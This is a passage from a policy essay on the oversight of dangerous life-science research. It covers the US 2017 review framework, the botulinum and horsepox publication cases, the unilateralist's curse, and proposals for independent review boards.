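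The working group therefore thought that oversight would work best before and during an experiment. Its members admitted that this would not catch everything, since nobody can reliably predict from a proposal that an experiment will produce alarming results. In *Options for Management of Potentially Dangerous Information Generated by Life Sciences Research*, Imperiale and Relman (2017) also pointed out that computer modelling, such as the milk-supply study, usually happens in places where nobody reviews biosafety or biosecurity.

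### The 2017 guidance and the secret reviews

In January 2017 OSTP told agencies what kind of review would let them end the pause. Its *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms* (2017) concerned "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens", meaning pathogens that somebody has made more transmissible or more virulent and that would probably spread uncontrollably among people and cause serious illness or death. The guidance was "not binding on agencies" and left redaction voluntary. OSTP postponed the question of privately funded research until after a first evaluation.

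The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted its version in December 2017, and BioCentury's *Federal funding ban lifted for pathogen research* (2017) reported the end of the pause the same day. Under HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017), which the government has since replaced, an agency such as NIH first decided whether a proposal involved an enhanced pathogen. If so, it referred the proposal to a departmental group with members from fields including biosecurity, law, ethics and public health. The group checked the proposal against eight criteria, including that no safer method would work as well and that the research was ethically justifiable, and made a recommendation. The agency then made the final decision. The group had much more expertise than a journal or a university committee usually had, but it saw only the proposals the agency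 chose to refer, and the framework did not reserve a place for a lay member.

HHS had been running a similar but narrower review since 2013, for proposed research that might make H5N1, and later another bird flu virus, spread through the air between mammals. One condition for funding was that scientists would share the results broadly. In 2017 HHS asked instead that scientists communicate their results "responsibly".

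Both reviews took place in private. The framework listed the reviewers' fields but did not require HHS to publish their names or their reasons. The NSABB Working Group reported in 2016 that some people wanted more openness, and that confidentiality made it hard for outsiders to assess how well the reviews worked. It also gave the argument for secrecy, that reviewers need to see unpublished science, commercial secrets and personal information, and to talk frankly about matters sensitive to national security. This is a good reason to withhold parts of a proposal, but a weaker one for withholding the reviewers' names or a summary of why they approved it.

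HHS later put some review outcomes online. *Research Reviews*, from its emergency preparedness office, ASPR, describes two projects that had lost their gain-of-function funding in the pause. In 2018 the reviewers found both acceptable with changes, which became conditions of funding. ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework* adds a 2019 project whose enhanced-pathogen work NIH did not fund, and a 2024 proposal. HHS gives no details of the 2024 proposal because it was never funded. Refusals would best show what the reviewers considered unacceptable, so withholding details of unfunded proposals hides some of the most useful evidence about their judgement.

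### The botulinum sequence

In 2013 the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* received a paper about a new botulinum toxin, discovered in a patient, that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralise. Rules about planned experiments could not have prevented this finding, because nobody had set out to make the toxin. After consulting government officials, the authors left out its genetic sequence. According to Imperiale and Casadevall, the worry was that someone could use the sequence to make a poison doctors could not treat. The journal published the rest and promised to keep the sequence confidential until an antidote was available.

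This was the kind of redaction the NSABB had wanted for the bird flu papers, and it went ahead without a law or a new government system. It helped that the authors were willing, that the condition for release was clear, and that a single sequence is easier to remove from a paper than a whole set of methods and results.

Later work showed that existing antitoxins did neutralise the toxin, which removed the main reason for withholding the sequence. Imperiale and Casadevall still think that withholding it was the responsible choice given what people believed at the time. But without the sequence, other laboratories could not verify the claim that had justified the secrecy. If the toxin had been as dangerous as it seemed, withholding the sequence would also have delayed a treatment. It would have been better to restrict access, giving the sequence at once to a few outside laboratories able to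 test the toxin.

### The horsepox virus

Horsepox does not harm people, but it is a close relative of smallpox, which killed hundreds of millions before vaccination eradicated it by 1980. Only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, are now supposed to hold smallpox. In 2016 David Evans and Ryan Noyce of the University of Alberta made infectious horsepox without a sample of the virus. Critics feared that publishing an account of the work would make it easier for others to recreate smallpox. The journalist Ed Yong noted in *A controversial virus study reveals a critical flaw* that few people are now immunised against smallpox and vaccine reserves are limited.

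Tonix Pharmaceuticals, a New York company, paid for the work and owns the virus. Its head, Seth Lederman, told NPR, in *Did Pox Virus Research Put Potential Profits Ahead of Public Safety?*, that because success had seemed so unlikely, the team had perhaps thought less about the implications than people would expect, though it had kept them in mind. He said the team had followed all the regulations that applied in Canada. The university's lawyers also reviewed the manuscript to check that publishing it would be legal, and consulted Canada's foreign affairs and public health agencies. By Evans's and Lederman's accounts, these checks established that the work and the paper broke no rules, but neither man mentions anyone outside the project who weighed the benefits against the risks before the experiment.

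Evans and Lederman gave several reasons for making the virus. Lederman suspected from historical writings that the original smallpox vaccine had come from a disease of horses, so he thought horsepox might make a safer vaccine than the current ones. Evans expected the techniques to help turn pox viruses into other vaccines and cancer treatments. He also told a WHO committee that he had wanted to show that a pox virus could be recreated in practice. Tonix also had a financial incentive, because if US regulators approved the vaccine, the company could receive a voucher for faster review of another drug and sell the voucher, potentially for hundreds of millions of dollars.

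The biosecurity scholar Gregory Koblentz examined this case in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales* (2018). He argued that the full benefit depended on four assumptions:

- the modern smallpox vaccine descends directly from horsepox
- horsepox would be safer as a vaccine than the virus now in use
- current smallpox vaccines are not safe enough
- there is significant demand for a new one

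Koblentz doubted all four, and thought the business case even weaker than the science. The voucher partly offsets the lack of demand, since Tonix could profit from an approved vaccine that hardly anybody bought, but that profit would not benefit the public. Even Evans was unsure that horsepox would make a better vaccine, and told NPR that he could argue either side "depending on the day of the week". Koblentz's critique is less effective against the hope that the techniques would be useful for other medicines. That benefit is harder to estimate, though pursuing it did not obviously require a close relative of smallpox.

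The team may not have needed to make the virus. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had a natural sample from 1976, which Evans tracked down in 2014. He told NPR that the CDC would have supplied it for research, but that some forgotten restriction on its use might have interfered with selling a vaccine. The published paper described the only known specimen as "unavailable for investigation". Lederman said he learned of the sample only in February 2017 and would not have wanted to make the virus had he known earlier. Evans said the confusion was probably his fault, although he thought they had discussed the sample.

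### The journal's review

At least two journals rejected the paper, and at least one mentioned biosecurity. *PLOS One* sent it to its standing panel for research that might endanger the public. The panel's chairman, Grant McFadden, was a poxvirus researcher who knew Evans well and served on a WHO smallpox committee. He and about six colleagues discussed the paper by email for a couple of weeks. They consulted no outside security experts because, McFadden said, they had enough "internal expertise to make a call".

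Everyone who gave a view thought the scientific value outweighed the concerns. McFadden argued that the paper built on published methods and would not help a terrorist or a hostile state. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, disagreed. He said the paper contained things that he would not know how to do and that nobody had done before. He would not name them for fear of drawing attention to them, so others could not easily assess his objection.

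Several people wrote to the journal before publication to urge it to reconsider, including Tom Inglesby, who directed a health security centre at Johns Hopkins. Another letter asked whether the journal could hold back some details to allow time for wider discussion, a request Relman thought very reasonable. Atlas, who sat on the panel, did not see the letters until a few days before publication and doubted that they would have changed his mind. *PLOS One* published the paper in January 2018.

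The panel improved on the *Journal of Virology*'s handling of the mousepox paper, since its members at least asked about misuse. But they had little independence from the field. Arturo Casadevall, who edited the microbiology journal *mBio*, also doubted that scientific experts could judge how others might misapply such a result. He wanted a national board that editors could turn to. The NSABB already existed, but it advised the government, and no American agency had funded this work.

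### Why nobody stopped it

Tonix could have declined to pay, and the university could have refused the contract. The Canadian authorities had legal power over the laboratory, but they could enforce only existing rules, which Lederman said the team obeyed. The CDC could offer its sample but had no say in what Evans did instead.

WHO had an earlier warning than most. In 2015 Evans served on a WHO working group studying how new technology might allow people to recreate smallpox, and he declared that he was discussing a contract with a company interested in making a pox virus. "They knew I was doing this," he told NPR. However, members make such declarations so that WHO can manage conflicts of interest, not to ask its permission. WHO's smallpox committee oversees research on the remaining stocks of smallpox, so horsepox was outside its remit. The virus already existed when Evans told that committee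 about it in November 2016, in a late addition to the agenda. Endy, who was at his first meeting, called the work "a unilateral act". WHO ended Evans's membership in 2017, after he declared his work with Tonix.

The American rules would probably not have covered the project even if NIH had paid for it. The 2012 list included smallpox but not horsepox, the pause covered only influenza, SARS and MERS, and a virus harmless to people could not meet the 2017 definition. In May 2016 the NSABB's working group had recommended overseeing research by US companies regardless of who funded it. That oversight might have extended to Tonix, but again only for work on pathogens likely to cause a pandemic.

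That left the decision to the journals. Several could refuse the paper, but only one had to accept it, which made this another example of the unilateralist's curse. The MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt later based a general argument on the case. A refusal by *PLOS One* might not have kept the work private for long anyway. Lederman said that Tonix needed a publication to talk to investors and partners, and that a patent application would have made the work public. It had also been public knowledge since 2017 that the team had made the virus, so the idea was already out and an editor could withhold only the details that Endy thought were new.

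## The case against researchers deciding alone, and the replies

Critics of letting researchers decide alone object to decisions like the horsepox one. They have developed their arguments about researchers' knowledge, interests and right to decide mostly since 2007, and defenders of the usual practice have good replies to some of them.

### Security expertise and laboratory skill

Some of the evidence about who might misuse a finding is secret, so biologists and editors cannot see it. The bioethicist Michael Selgelid made this argument in a 2007 article. Evans and colleagues, including Selgelid, use it to conclude that scientists are badly placed to assess the risk.

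*Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, by Gregory Lewis and colleagues, explains why such information could change a decision. If the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, such as hostile governments, they can probably discover an easy result themselves, so publishing it mainly helps defenders. But if the likely attackers are numerous and unskilled, most of them might never find it, and publishing it could be dangerous. A harmful project also tends to need several pieces of information, and the hardest one to find is the most dangerous to release. Peer reviewers do not ordinarily consider which piece a paper supplies.

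Lewis and colleagues therefore want scientists to anticipate dangerous results before an experiment, work out how much each result would help well-meaning and hostile users, and release it in the way that most disadvantages the hostile ones. By this standard, the mousepox paper needed a stronger justification than the botulinum sequence, because a vaccine-resistant smallpox could threaten civilisation, while the toxin would at worst have been a new weapon of terror. Lewis and colleagues also warn that public concern about biological weapons can encourage people to develop them. Japan did so after inferring from an international ban that Western powers thought the weapons useful, and American fear of bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to start its own programme.

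The usual reply is that security analysts know too little about laboratories. Much of biology depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that a written method does not convey. *Dual-use research and the H5N1 bird flu* (Engel-Glatter, 2014) collects evidence of how hard this skill is to acquire. The sociologist Harry Collins described Western physicists who could not repeat a published Russian result until they had watched closely how the experiment worked. Members of Wimmer's poliovirus group told the researcher Kathleen Vogel that the hardest steps in their work were more than 20 years old and still difficult for experienced people. A substantial part of the Soviet smallpox programme never produced a workable weapon, despite having experts, time and detailed protocols. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, modern equipment and members with graduate training, but failed to produce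 and spread anthrax or botulinum toxin.

Engel-Glatter concludes that cutting the methods from a paper does not reduce the threat, because untrained people could not follow them and a skilled team could work them out from textbooks. But she accepts that the cuts would significantly delay the skilled team, and a delay is useful if it gives others time to prepare a treatment. Her argument also leaves out people between these extremes, such as experienced biologists from a neighbouring field who have the general skills but don't know which approach works. The need for tacit knowledge also doesn't stop insiders, such as the government scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters. Lewis and colleagues add that tacit knowledge may become less of a barrier as biology becomes easier to do.

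The failures that Engel-Glatter cites are still good evidence that people can't simply follow a paper to reproduce its results. Security analysts without laboratory experience may well overestimate what a reader could do with one. This is a reason to give virologists a say in the decision, but not to let them decide alone.

Security specialists also disagree among themselves. *Anonymous answers*, published by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, collects the views of 11 biosecurity experts. One thought people underestimated bad actors, while another doubted that an attacker could do work that takes virologists decades of training. Another complained that the field trusts small groups of people "from very similar backgrounds" to solve its problems. One expert said that a few people had gained great influence by using worries about dangerous information, and that they made too many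 mistakes on subjects where others could check their work. Eleven experts chosen by one organisation may not be typical, but their complaints suggest that security specialists can be insular too.

### Careers, budgets and blame

Because authors and journals gain from publication, Evans and colleagues expect a voluntary system to release some papers that it should hold back. Eyal, Leshabari and Sarker (2024), in *Dual-use research and research using enhanced pathogens in high-income countries*, point out that some US virologists who are wary of regulation have funding that depends on the rules. When OSTP invited comments on new rules in 2023, it welcomed views from anyone but particularly sought them from the institutions and researchers the rules would cover. Eyal and colleagues thought it odd to listen most closely to the people being overseen.

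The wish to publish may also affect which experiments researchers do. Some virologists told The New Atlantis privately that leading journals may favour experiments with real biological material over computer simulations and other safer alternatives.

In *Antipodal Biosecurity?*, Smith and Kamradt-Scott (2014) observe that scientists, like most special interest groups, prefer self-regulation. Smith and Kamradt-Scott still think self-regulation might be a practical solution for publications, but they want independent review to be a condition of federal funding.

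Officials have the opposite interest, because the public is more likely to blame them for a misused paper than for a cure that never appears. Evans and colleagues therefore expect regulators to exaggerate harms and undervalue benefits. Governments can also have political reasons for calling research dangerous or inconvenient. In 2003, for example, officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency tried to suppress data on climate change. Advisers may not be independent either. NIH coordinated the NSABB and had funded the bird flu studies. In 2014, as concern about the safety of gain-of-function research was growing, it dismissed the board's remaining original members.

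Moving the decision from scientists to officials would therefore probably replace one bias with the opposite one. Eyal and colleagues point out that only a few virology laboratories do the most dangerous research, and that most microbiologists gain nothing when it escapes oversight. These microbiologists could judge the science without risking their own grants, though they would still have much the same training as the researchers and many of the same colleagues.

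### The people at risk

Eyal and colleagues base much of their case on the democratic principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. A pandemic might do the most harm in poorer countries, where many people live close together and would struggle to get vaccines and drugs. They would also typically wait many years for any treatment the research produced. Rich countries do most of this research, so they make most of the decisions and enjoy the benefits first, while people elsewhere bear much of the risk.

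In 2015 Nicholas Evans, Marc Lipsitch and Meira Levinson compared the public with volunteers in medical experiments, as The New Atlantis recounts. A volunteer can refuse to take part, but people outside a laboratory cannot refuse the risk of a virus escaping from it. They wanted to apply a rule from the Nuremberg Code, written after the Nazi medical experiments, which requires a study to promise benefits "unprocurable by other methods". They were writing about accidents, but the comparison also fits publication, since nobody asks the public before releasing a paper that could help someone build a virus.

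Defenders of scientific freedom reply that it serves these people too, because they benefit from medicine, which advances faster when scientists can choose their own questions and build on one another's results. Arturo Casadevall, Don Howard and Michael Imperiale added in 2014 that a better understanding of nature is itself a benefit, and that counting it might justify taking more risk.

This is a good argument for openness in general, but it doesn't show that openness is best for every finding. *The dual use of research ethics committees* cites work arguing that freedom for its own sake may not be reason enough when the alternative is preventing mass casualties. It also notes that scientists can often confirm a result without publishing every detail. The reply is weakest for people who would receive the benefits last. But nobody could ask everyone who might catch a virus for an opinion on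 each manuscript, so in practice the democratic argument supports having representatives agree on rules in advance.

The philosophers Heather Douglas and T. Y. Branch argue, according to The New Atlantis, that scientists appeal to autonomy to claim a "special dispensation" from the responsibility that everyone else has for the foreseeable effects of their actions. One objection is that nobody can foresee where basic research will lead. The chemist who worked out the composition of ammonia in 1785 could not have known that the discovery would help Germany make munitions in the First World War. Douglas and Branch answer that scientists are responsible only for what they can foresee. A finding that its authors recognise as dangerous clearly falls within that limit.

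Other critics worry that giving scientists this responsibility would just give them more power. The sociologist Edward Shils thought that weighing such moral questions for society lay beyond scientists' training and legitimate role. The writer Irving Kristol suspected that scientists who spoke of social responsibility mostly wanted to run things. Douglas and Branch can accept much of this. They argue that researchers have a duty to consider the consequences of a paper, and a researcher could fulfil that duty by asking somebody else to decide.

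*How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*, the 2025 New Atlantis essay that reports these arguments, blames virologists for keeping the discussion among experts. They took part in policy debates mostly in technical terms and inside official institutions. At a 2015 workshop, Fouchier answered Lipsitch's estimates of risk by saying, "I prefer no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense." The essay argues that better numbers would not have settled the matter, because how much risk a society should accept is a moral and political question. Most people had never heard of gain-of-function research before Covid, and virologists had never made a forceful public case for it. When the second Trump administration prepared to ban the research, few people in Washington wanted to hear their defence.

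The essay's account of the virologists' behaviour is convincing, but it is harder to tell how much that behaviour reduced trust in them. Covid, the unresolved dispute over its origin and partisan politics would have damaged trust in any case, as the essay partly concedes. The Cambridge review board of 1976 somewhat supports the essay's advice, since residents there heard both sides and let the research go ahead.

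### The arithmetic of acting alone

The unilateralist's curse can affect even well-informed and unselfish researchers. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them want to keep it secret, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. He means well, but the most optimistic member of a group is likely to be the one who most overestimates the value of publication.

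Suppose five teams have the same dangerous finding, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The figures in this example are illustrative, not estimates. Each team holds back with probability 0.9, so all five hold back with probability 0.9^5, or 59%, and the chance that at least one publishes is 41%. In general, if n teams each err independently with probability p, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which rises toward 100% as the number of teams grows.

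If the five teams voted and accepted the result, the majority would be wrong only if at least three teams were wrong, which would happen 0.9% of the time. But this improvement depends on the teams making different mistakes. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote reduces bias only if the voters' biases are at least partly independent.

Insular teams might not meet that condition. Suppose that 8 percentage points of each team's 10% error rate come from one shared blind spot, perhaps because none of the teams knows anything about hostile states. Then all five are wrong together in 8% of cases, and in the rest each is wrong about 2% of the time for reasons of its own. Each team is still wrong 10% of the time overall, but voting now helps much less.

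| How the five teams' mistakes arise | Any team can publish | Majority decides |
|---|---|---|
| All mistakes independent | 41% | 0.9% |
| 8 of the 10 points from a shared blind spot | 18% | 8% |

If three of the five voters are instead outsiders who are also wrong 10% of the time, but independently of everyone else, the majority's error falls from 8% to about 2.4%. If the outsiders understand the science poorly and are each wrong 30% of the time, the error rises to about 8.5%, slightly worse than with five insiders. Outsiders therefore don't need to be as good as the specialists, but they need to be reasonably competent and to make different mistakes.

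Giving each reviewer a veto creates the opposite danger. If any one of five reviewers can block a paper, and each wrongly objects to a harmless one 10% of the time, they will block 41% of harmless papers. The formula is the same, but now the most pessimistic reviewer decides. Cautious officials on a review body could also all underestimate the benefits of research, and a majority vote would not correct that either.

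Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone should become less willing to do so. They might discuss the evidence first, although discussing a dangerous finding could itself leak it. They could also require stronger evidence before acting, especially when more people are in the same position. In one version of the model, four people who cannot communicate should each act only if the estimated value of acting is at least one standard deviation above zero. The simplest approach is to follow an existing rule, hold a vote or imagine how a vote would turn out. Dissenters can keep their view but should not act on it.

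They suggest that the journal editors' 2003 agreement may have worked this way. It can't have helped much, since so few journals took part.

Choosing the voters is also difficult. If only people able to produce the finding can vote, the electorate will exclude those who thought the work was a bad idea and never learned how to do it. A vote among virologists who make such viruses could therefore be skewed towards publication, even if none of them cared about their careers. Bostrom and colleagues consider including everyone the decision affects but do not settle the question.

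They also admit that history may not support their principle, because many people who made important progress defied their contemporaries. One of their examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access would presumably have objected. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies were probably too deferential, so some rashness did good. The curse may be more of a problem now because modern science rewards originality. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, uses their admission about history against them.

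*Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) modeled scientists who like to agree with their colleagues and found that conformity, on the whole, led to less successful science. This is a strong reason not to apply the principle to ordinary disagreements. It is a weaker objection to applying it to dangerous papers, because a group can usually publish a paper it wrongly withheld but cannot take back one it wrongly published.

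### Advice before the experiment

Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, warned that "it takes just one well-meaning scientist" to release a dangerous idea permanently. He objected that experts had discussed the safety of the horsepox work only after it was done, as in earlier disputes, and called institutions that operate this way "broken". He did not try to settle whether the horsepox paper had been justified. Scientists hide their plans because a rival might get there first, so they miss advice from people who could spot a danger or suggest a safer experiment. The horsepox team, for example, might have learned just as much by making a virus of similar size without a deadly relative.

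Esvelt proposed peer review of research plans. In some fields, scientists could publish their plans and let anyone comment. He and his colleagues had tried something similar with gene drives, which spread an engineered trait through a wild population. Before describing the technology, they consulted experts from several fields, who agreed that it would be hard to misuse. Plans for synthetic viruses that can infect mammals could themselves be hazardous, so for these he preferred confidential review by people from different fields with no conflict of interest. He thought that early advice would make research faster as well as safer, which might persuade scientists who dislike regulation.

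Good advice would reduce each team's chance of error in the formula, but not the number of teams. Confidential review also means that more people learn of the idea, and a reviewer in the same field might be tempted to use it. The review would be only advisory, so a determined researcher could ignore it, and it would not catch every surprise. Even so, it can prevent a dangerous finding from being made at all, as a funder's refusal can.

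Esvelt also wanted all companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders, so that published information would be less useful to anyone without a legitimate laboratory. He estimated that governments could subsidise screened DNA for about $500 million a year, compared with the roughly $7 billion the US spends on biodefence. Secrecy can also hinder screening. One expert complained to 80,000 Hours that the government does not give the people who check orders all the sequences it considers dangerous.

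### Censorship and its safeguards

Evans and colleagues go further than Esvelt and argue that governments may sometimes forbid publication. They imagine a laboratory that discovers an easy way to make something as contagious, deadly and untreatable as smallpox. Anyone who insisted that its scientists alone should decide whether to publish would have to believe that scientific freedom outweighs almost any number of deaths. Evans and colleagues would let a government in such a case limit the details to people who need them to prepare a defence.

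Repressive governments also justify censorship by pointing to danger, and Evans and colleagues take this objection seriously. A well-meaning censor can also do harm, because researchers may avoid harmless projects if they cannot predict its decisions. Lowen, Casadevall and colleagues (2023), in *Oversight of Pathogen Research Must Be Carefully Calibrated and Clearly Defined*, asked for clear definitions in official oversight. *Pathogen Security* presents voluntary guidelines as an alternative to law, because scientists can update them as their judgement of a risk changes. Its precedent is Asilomar, which dealt with accidents rather than publication.

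Evans and colleagues propose that the body that decides should be independent of politicians who face elections, and that its staff should have as little reason as possible to exaggerate dangers. They also want its restrictions to meet the test that US courts apply to laws restricting what people may say. Each restriction must serve a compelling interest, go no further than that interest requires and use the least restrictive means available. Under this test, a regulator could not ban a paper if a delay would be enough. Withholding the botulinum sequence until an antitoxin was available came close to what they propose.

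They also want to limit what counts as a danger, using a distinction from the philosopher Thomas Scanlon. A government may ban instructions for making bombs, because people can accept the ban and still make up their own minds about politics. It has no right to ban revolutionary writing, even if that also leads to violence, because people would then be letting the government decide which opinions they could hear. Instructions for causing a pandemic are like instructions for making bombs, but evidence about climate change is not, even if a government finds it inconvenient.

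Censorship may also fail, because an author can post a paper online or a rival abroad can publish first. Evans and colleagues answer that even partial success would be worthwhile if the alternative might kill billions, and that scientists in other fields have worked productively in secret. They also suggest limiting the most dangerous experiments to a few laboratories. Richard Ebright told Congress in 2014 that the United States should cut its roughly 1,500 high-containment laboratories to between 25 and 50. But secrecy has drawbacks even when it works, and some historians think it held back civilian nuclear power.

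These safeguards protect better against political abuse than against honest error. An independent body would still have to judge how dangerous a finding was, and the 18 NSABB members who voted on Fouchier's paper disagreed about that. The argument for censorship is therefore strongest when few people have seen a finding and hardly anyone disputes its danger, which would be true of very few papers.

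### What life scientists say

Biologists' opinions matter because most of these proposals need their cooperation. Engel-Glatter and Ienca's *Life scientists' views and perspectives on the regulation of dual-use research* (2017) sums up studies from before the bird flu dispute. In a British study from 2005 and an American one from 2009, most life scientists opposed regulating such research. Most of the Americans did not regard their own work as dual-use, even when it matched the Fink committee's list. But in another British study from 2005, most of the scientists interviewed thought regulation was worth considering, and they worked with dangerous agents on an official list.

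Between October 2012 and February 2013, Engel-Glatter interviewed 19 microbiologists, virologists and cell biologists working in Switzerland. Seventeen favoured some regulation and two opposed it. Of the ten who said what form it should take, five chose funding agencies, three an independent advisory board, one journals and one government. Most preferred regulation by the scientific community's own institutions, and most opposed removing the methods from the bird flu papers. Engel-Glatter and Ienca also report that many wanted a national advisory board and suggested including ethicists, security experts and members of the public.

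Oeschger and Jenal (2018), in *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, found less enthusiasm for rules. They held group discussions with 46 participants from a wider range of Swiss life sciences, about a quarter of whom worked on viruses or bacteria. Most thought that life scientists were best placed to judge the risks of misuse, and doubted that national regulations would be useful. The organisers had originally aimed for a voluntary code of conduct, but a majority of participants questioned even that, and some suggested a one-sentence promise like the Hippocratic Oath. The Swiss Academy of Sciences published a brochure instead of a code.

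The two studies' results may differ because the interviewees worked more closely with pathogens and spoke soon after the bird flu dispute. The difference is also smaller than it looks, since much of the "regulation" that the interviewees supported was self-regulation. Both samples were small and Swiss, and the interviews may have attracted people who already cared about the subject. David Resnik, who surveyed journals on their policies, had a similar impression of American attitudes. He told Holtcamp that most scientists want to publish without red tape and that most editors dislike outside interference.

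Almost none of Engel-Glatter's interviewees had considered how somebody might misuse their own research, and one recognised such a risk only during the interview. In the group discussions, too, only a small minority routinely thought about biosecurity. This casts doubt on the participants' belief that life scientists are the best judges of misuse. Engel-Glatter and Ienca concluded that self-regulation alone would probably not be enough, because scientists have little interest in delaying or stopping promising work. They also thought no other system would succeed without scientists' active support.

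## Proposals for review by security experts and the public

Others besides Engel-Glatter's interviewees have wanted outsiders on a review board. Since 2007, philosophers, security scholars, a national ethics council and US senators have all proposed new bodies to review dangerous research. They disagree mainly about how much power to take from scientists, and most have given more thought to security experts than to the public.

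### From the lone scientist to the government

Miller and Selgelid (2008), in *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-Use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences*, wrote the first book on the subject by professional ethicists. They challenged the Fink committee's preference for voluntary restraint and compared five arrangements, from the least restrictive to the most:

- Individual scientists and editors decide everything.
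- Universities and companies follow government safety rules, and a university's biosafety committee can stop an experiment.
- The same committees decide, but the law also requires licences for laboratories, background checks on staff and training in the risks of misuse.
- An independent authority has the final say over experiments and publications.
- The government has the final say over both.

Miller and Selgelid rejected letting individual scientists decide because some will behave badly, and even good ones lack security expertise and need publications. They rejected government control because officials tend to overvalue security and extend their own power. A government may also want dangerous research to continue in secret, which could make other countries suspect a weapons programme. They thought institutional control without licences or background checks was too weak. They could not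 choose between the stricter institutional system and the independent authority.

Under the stricter institutional system, university researchers and journal editors would still decide what to print. A committee could stop an experiment, but if an approved one produced an unexpectedly dangerous result, nobody in that system could stop the paper. Only the independent authority or the government could.

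The authority would consist of scientists, ethicists and security experts with the highest feasible clearance. University committees would settle most cases and refer the hard ones to the authority, which could audit the committees and overrule them. Its rules would bind companies as well as universities. Miller and Selgelid wanted restrictions mainly for results that someone could use directly to cause harm, not for results that would need much more research first. Scientists with clearance could still see the restricted details to check them.

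The main drawback is that researchers would learn only after finishing a project whether they could publish it. They might avoid the whole field, including work that would help defend against an attack. Miller and Selgelid suggested rewarding scientists in other ways, such as payments or medals. Breit had dealt with the same problem in 1940 by promising physicists eventual publication with the original dates, but a young biologist looking for a job would probably want a reward sooner.

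### The Maryland plan

A group at the University of Maryland designed a compulsory global system. In *Controlling Dangerous Pathogens*, Steinbruner, Harris and colleagues (2007) argued that the voluntary schemes favoured by scientific societies could not give robust protection on their own. John Steinbruner later proposed the international committee that would have controlled access to the bird flu papers. Steinbruner and colleagues thanked, among others, Gerald Fink and Ron Atlas, who had both worked on the Fink report, and Richard Ebright for their help.

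Under the plan, governments would license laboratories and their staff, and independent reviewers would have to approve certain projects before they began. A local body would review work that might turn a fairly harmless microbe into a threat, and a national body would review work on pathogens already known to be dangerous. An international body would review projects that could create something significantly worse than any existing pathogen, and it would also set the standards for everyone else. Steinbruner and colleagues pointed out that people already rely on independent scrutiny in other important matters, such as handling money.

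The system would cover companies as well as universities, so it could have required an outside review of the horsepox project before the virus was made. It would have been less certain to catch the mousepox result, because the two committees that reviewed that project in advance apparently raised no concern about misuse. A three-level system depends on someone recognising early that a project belongs at a higher level.

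The larger difficulty is getting governments to agree. Elisa Harris, one of the plan's designers, presented it in Geneva in August 2008 to experts from countries in the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. Harris (2008), in *Controlling Dangerous Pathogens*, said oversight had to reassure scientists that they would not face excessive regulation and reassure society that scientists were using biology appropriately.

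The treaty's history suggests how hard this would be. Harris (2019) writes in *Dual-Use Threats* that the treaty's members began studying ways to check compliance in 1991 and went on to negotiate a protocol. The European Union wanted declarations and inspections. China and some non-aligned countries wanted technical help and an end to export controls, while Russia tried to narrow what the treaty prohibited. US government departments wanted to protect biodefence programmes and the drug industry. In July 2001 the Bush administration rejected the draft, and the annual meetings that replaced the negotiations achieved little over the next decade. The Maryland plan went further than verifying a ban that governments had already accepted, because it would have asked them to let an international body approve or refuse civilian experiments.

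A country could adopt the local and national levels alone. That would improve its oversight, but a team refused permission there could still move the work abroad.

### The German dispute

In 2014 two groups of German advisers reached different conclusions about whether scientists needed a law. Sabine Salloch, a medical ethicist at the University of Greifswald, compares them in *The dual use of research ethics committees*.

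The German Ethics Council, which advises the parliament and government, wanted both education and legislation. It recommended a national code of conduct, a legal definition of dual-use research of concern and a national commission that researchers would have to consult. Several council members wanted to go further and have a federal authority approve or refuse suspect projects.

Germany's National Academy of Sciences and its main research funder, the German Research Foundation, preferred self-governance. They asked research institutions to write their own ethics rules and set up committees to advise on them. To help the institutions, they also created a joint committee of senior researchers from the biomedical and social sciences, law and theology. In 2016 they suggested that existing research ethics committees could take on the advisory role.

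By March 2018 some institutions had created new committees to review such research, and others had used existing ones. Some were still planning, and some did not intend to review it. Salloch found only anecdotal evidence of how the committees handled cases, so it is hard to say whether they worked.

Salloch doubts that research ethics committees suit this job. They normally protect participants in medical studies. A German committee has at least six members, usually including three with a background in clinical medicine, one qualified to be a judge and one expert in medical ethics. This group is more varied than the poxvirus colleagues who discussed the horsepox paper by email, but it includes nobody who studies terrorism or biological warfare. The committees have no established links with security agencies, which might be unwilling to give them secret information. Their scientific members,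 like their colleagues, also have an interest in seeing research go ahead.

She adds that a profession's code of ethics works by disciplining its own members, while the people most likely to misuse a paper may be outsiders. This is a good argument against relying on a code alone, but a committee of professionals could still be useful, since its job would be to control what colleagues release. The lack of security expertise is the more serious problem.

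Salloch wants scientists to run the training and advise colleagues who ask, while the law covers the most dangerous research. This seems sensible, because a researcher may discuss an early worry more freely with colleagues than with an official. However, a national commission would need its own access to secret evidence, or it would have the same weakness as the university committees.

### A call for central leadership

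In December 2015, Megan Palmer, Francis Fukuyama and David Relman of Stanford University published *A More Systematic Approach to Biological Risk* in *Science*. They argued that US policy had grown piecemeal, usually in reaction to a controversy, and relied too much on people with a stake in the research. They wanted clear government leadership and more involvement by experts outside the life sciences. Their article was mainly about who should be in charge and did not give a detailed design for a review board.

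The bird flu dispute supports their diagnosis, since NIH ran the board that judged research it had funded, and nobody had prepared a system for restricted access. A single responsible office could have built one before anybody needed it. But central leadership makes policy depend more on one administration, and a bad decision at the top would affect every agency.

### The Life Sciences Research Security Board

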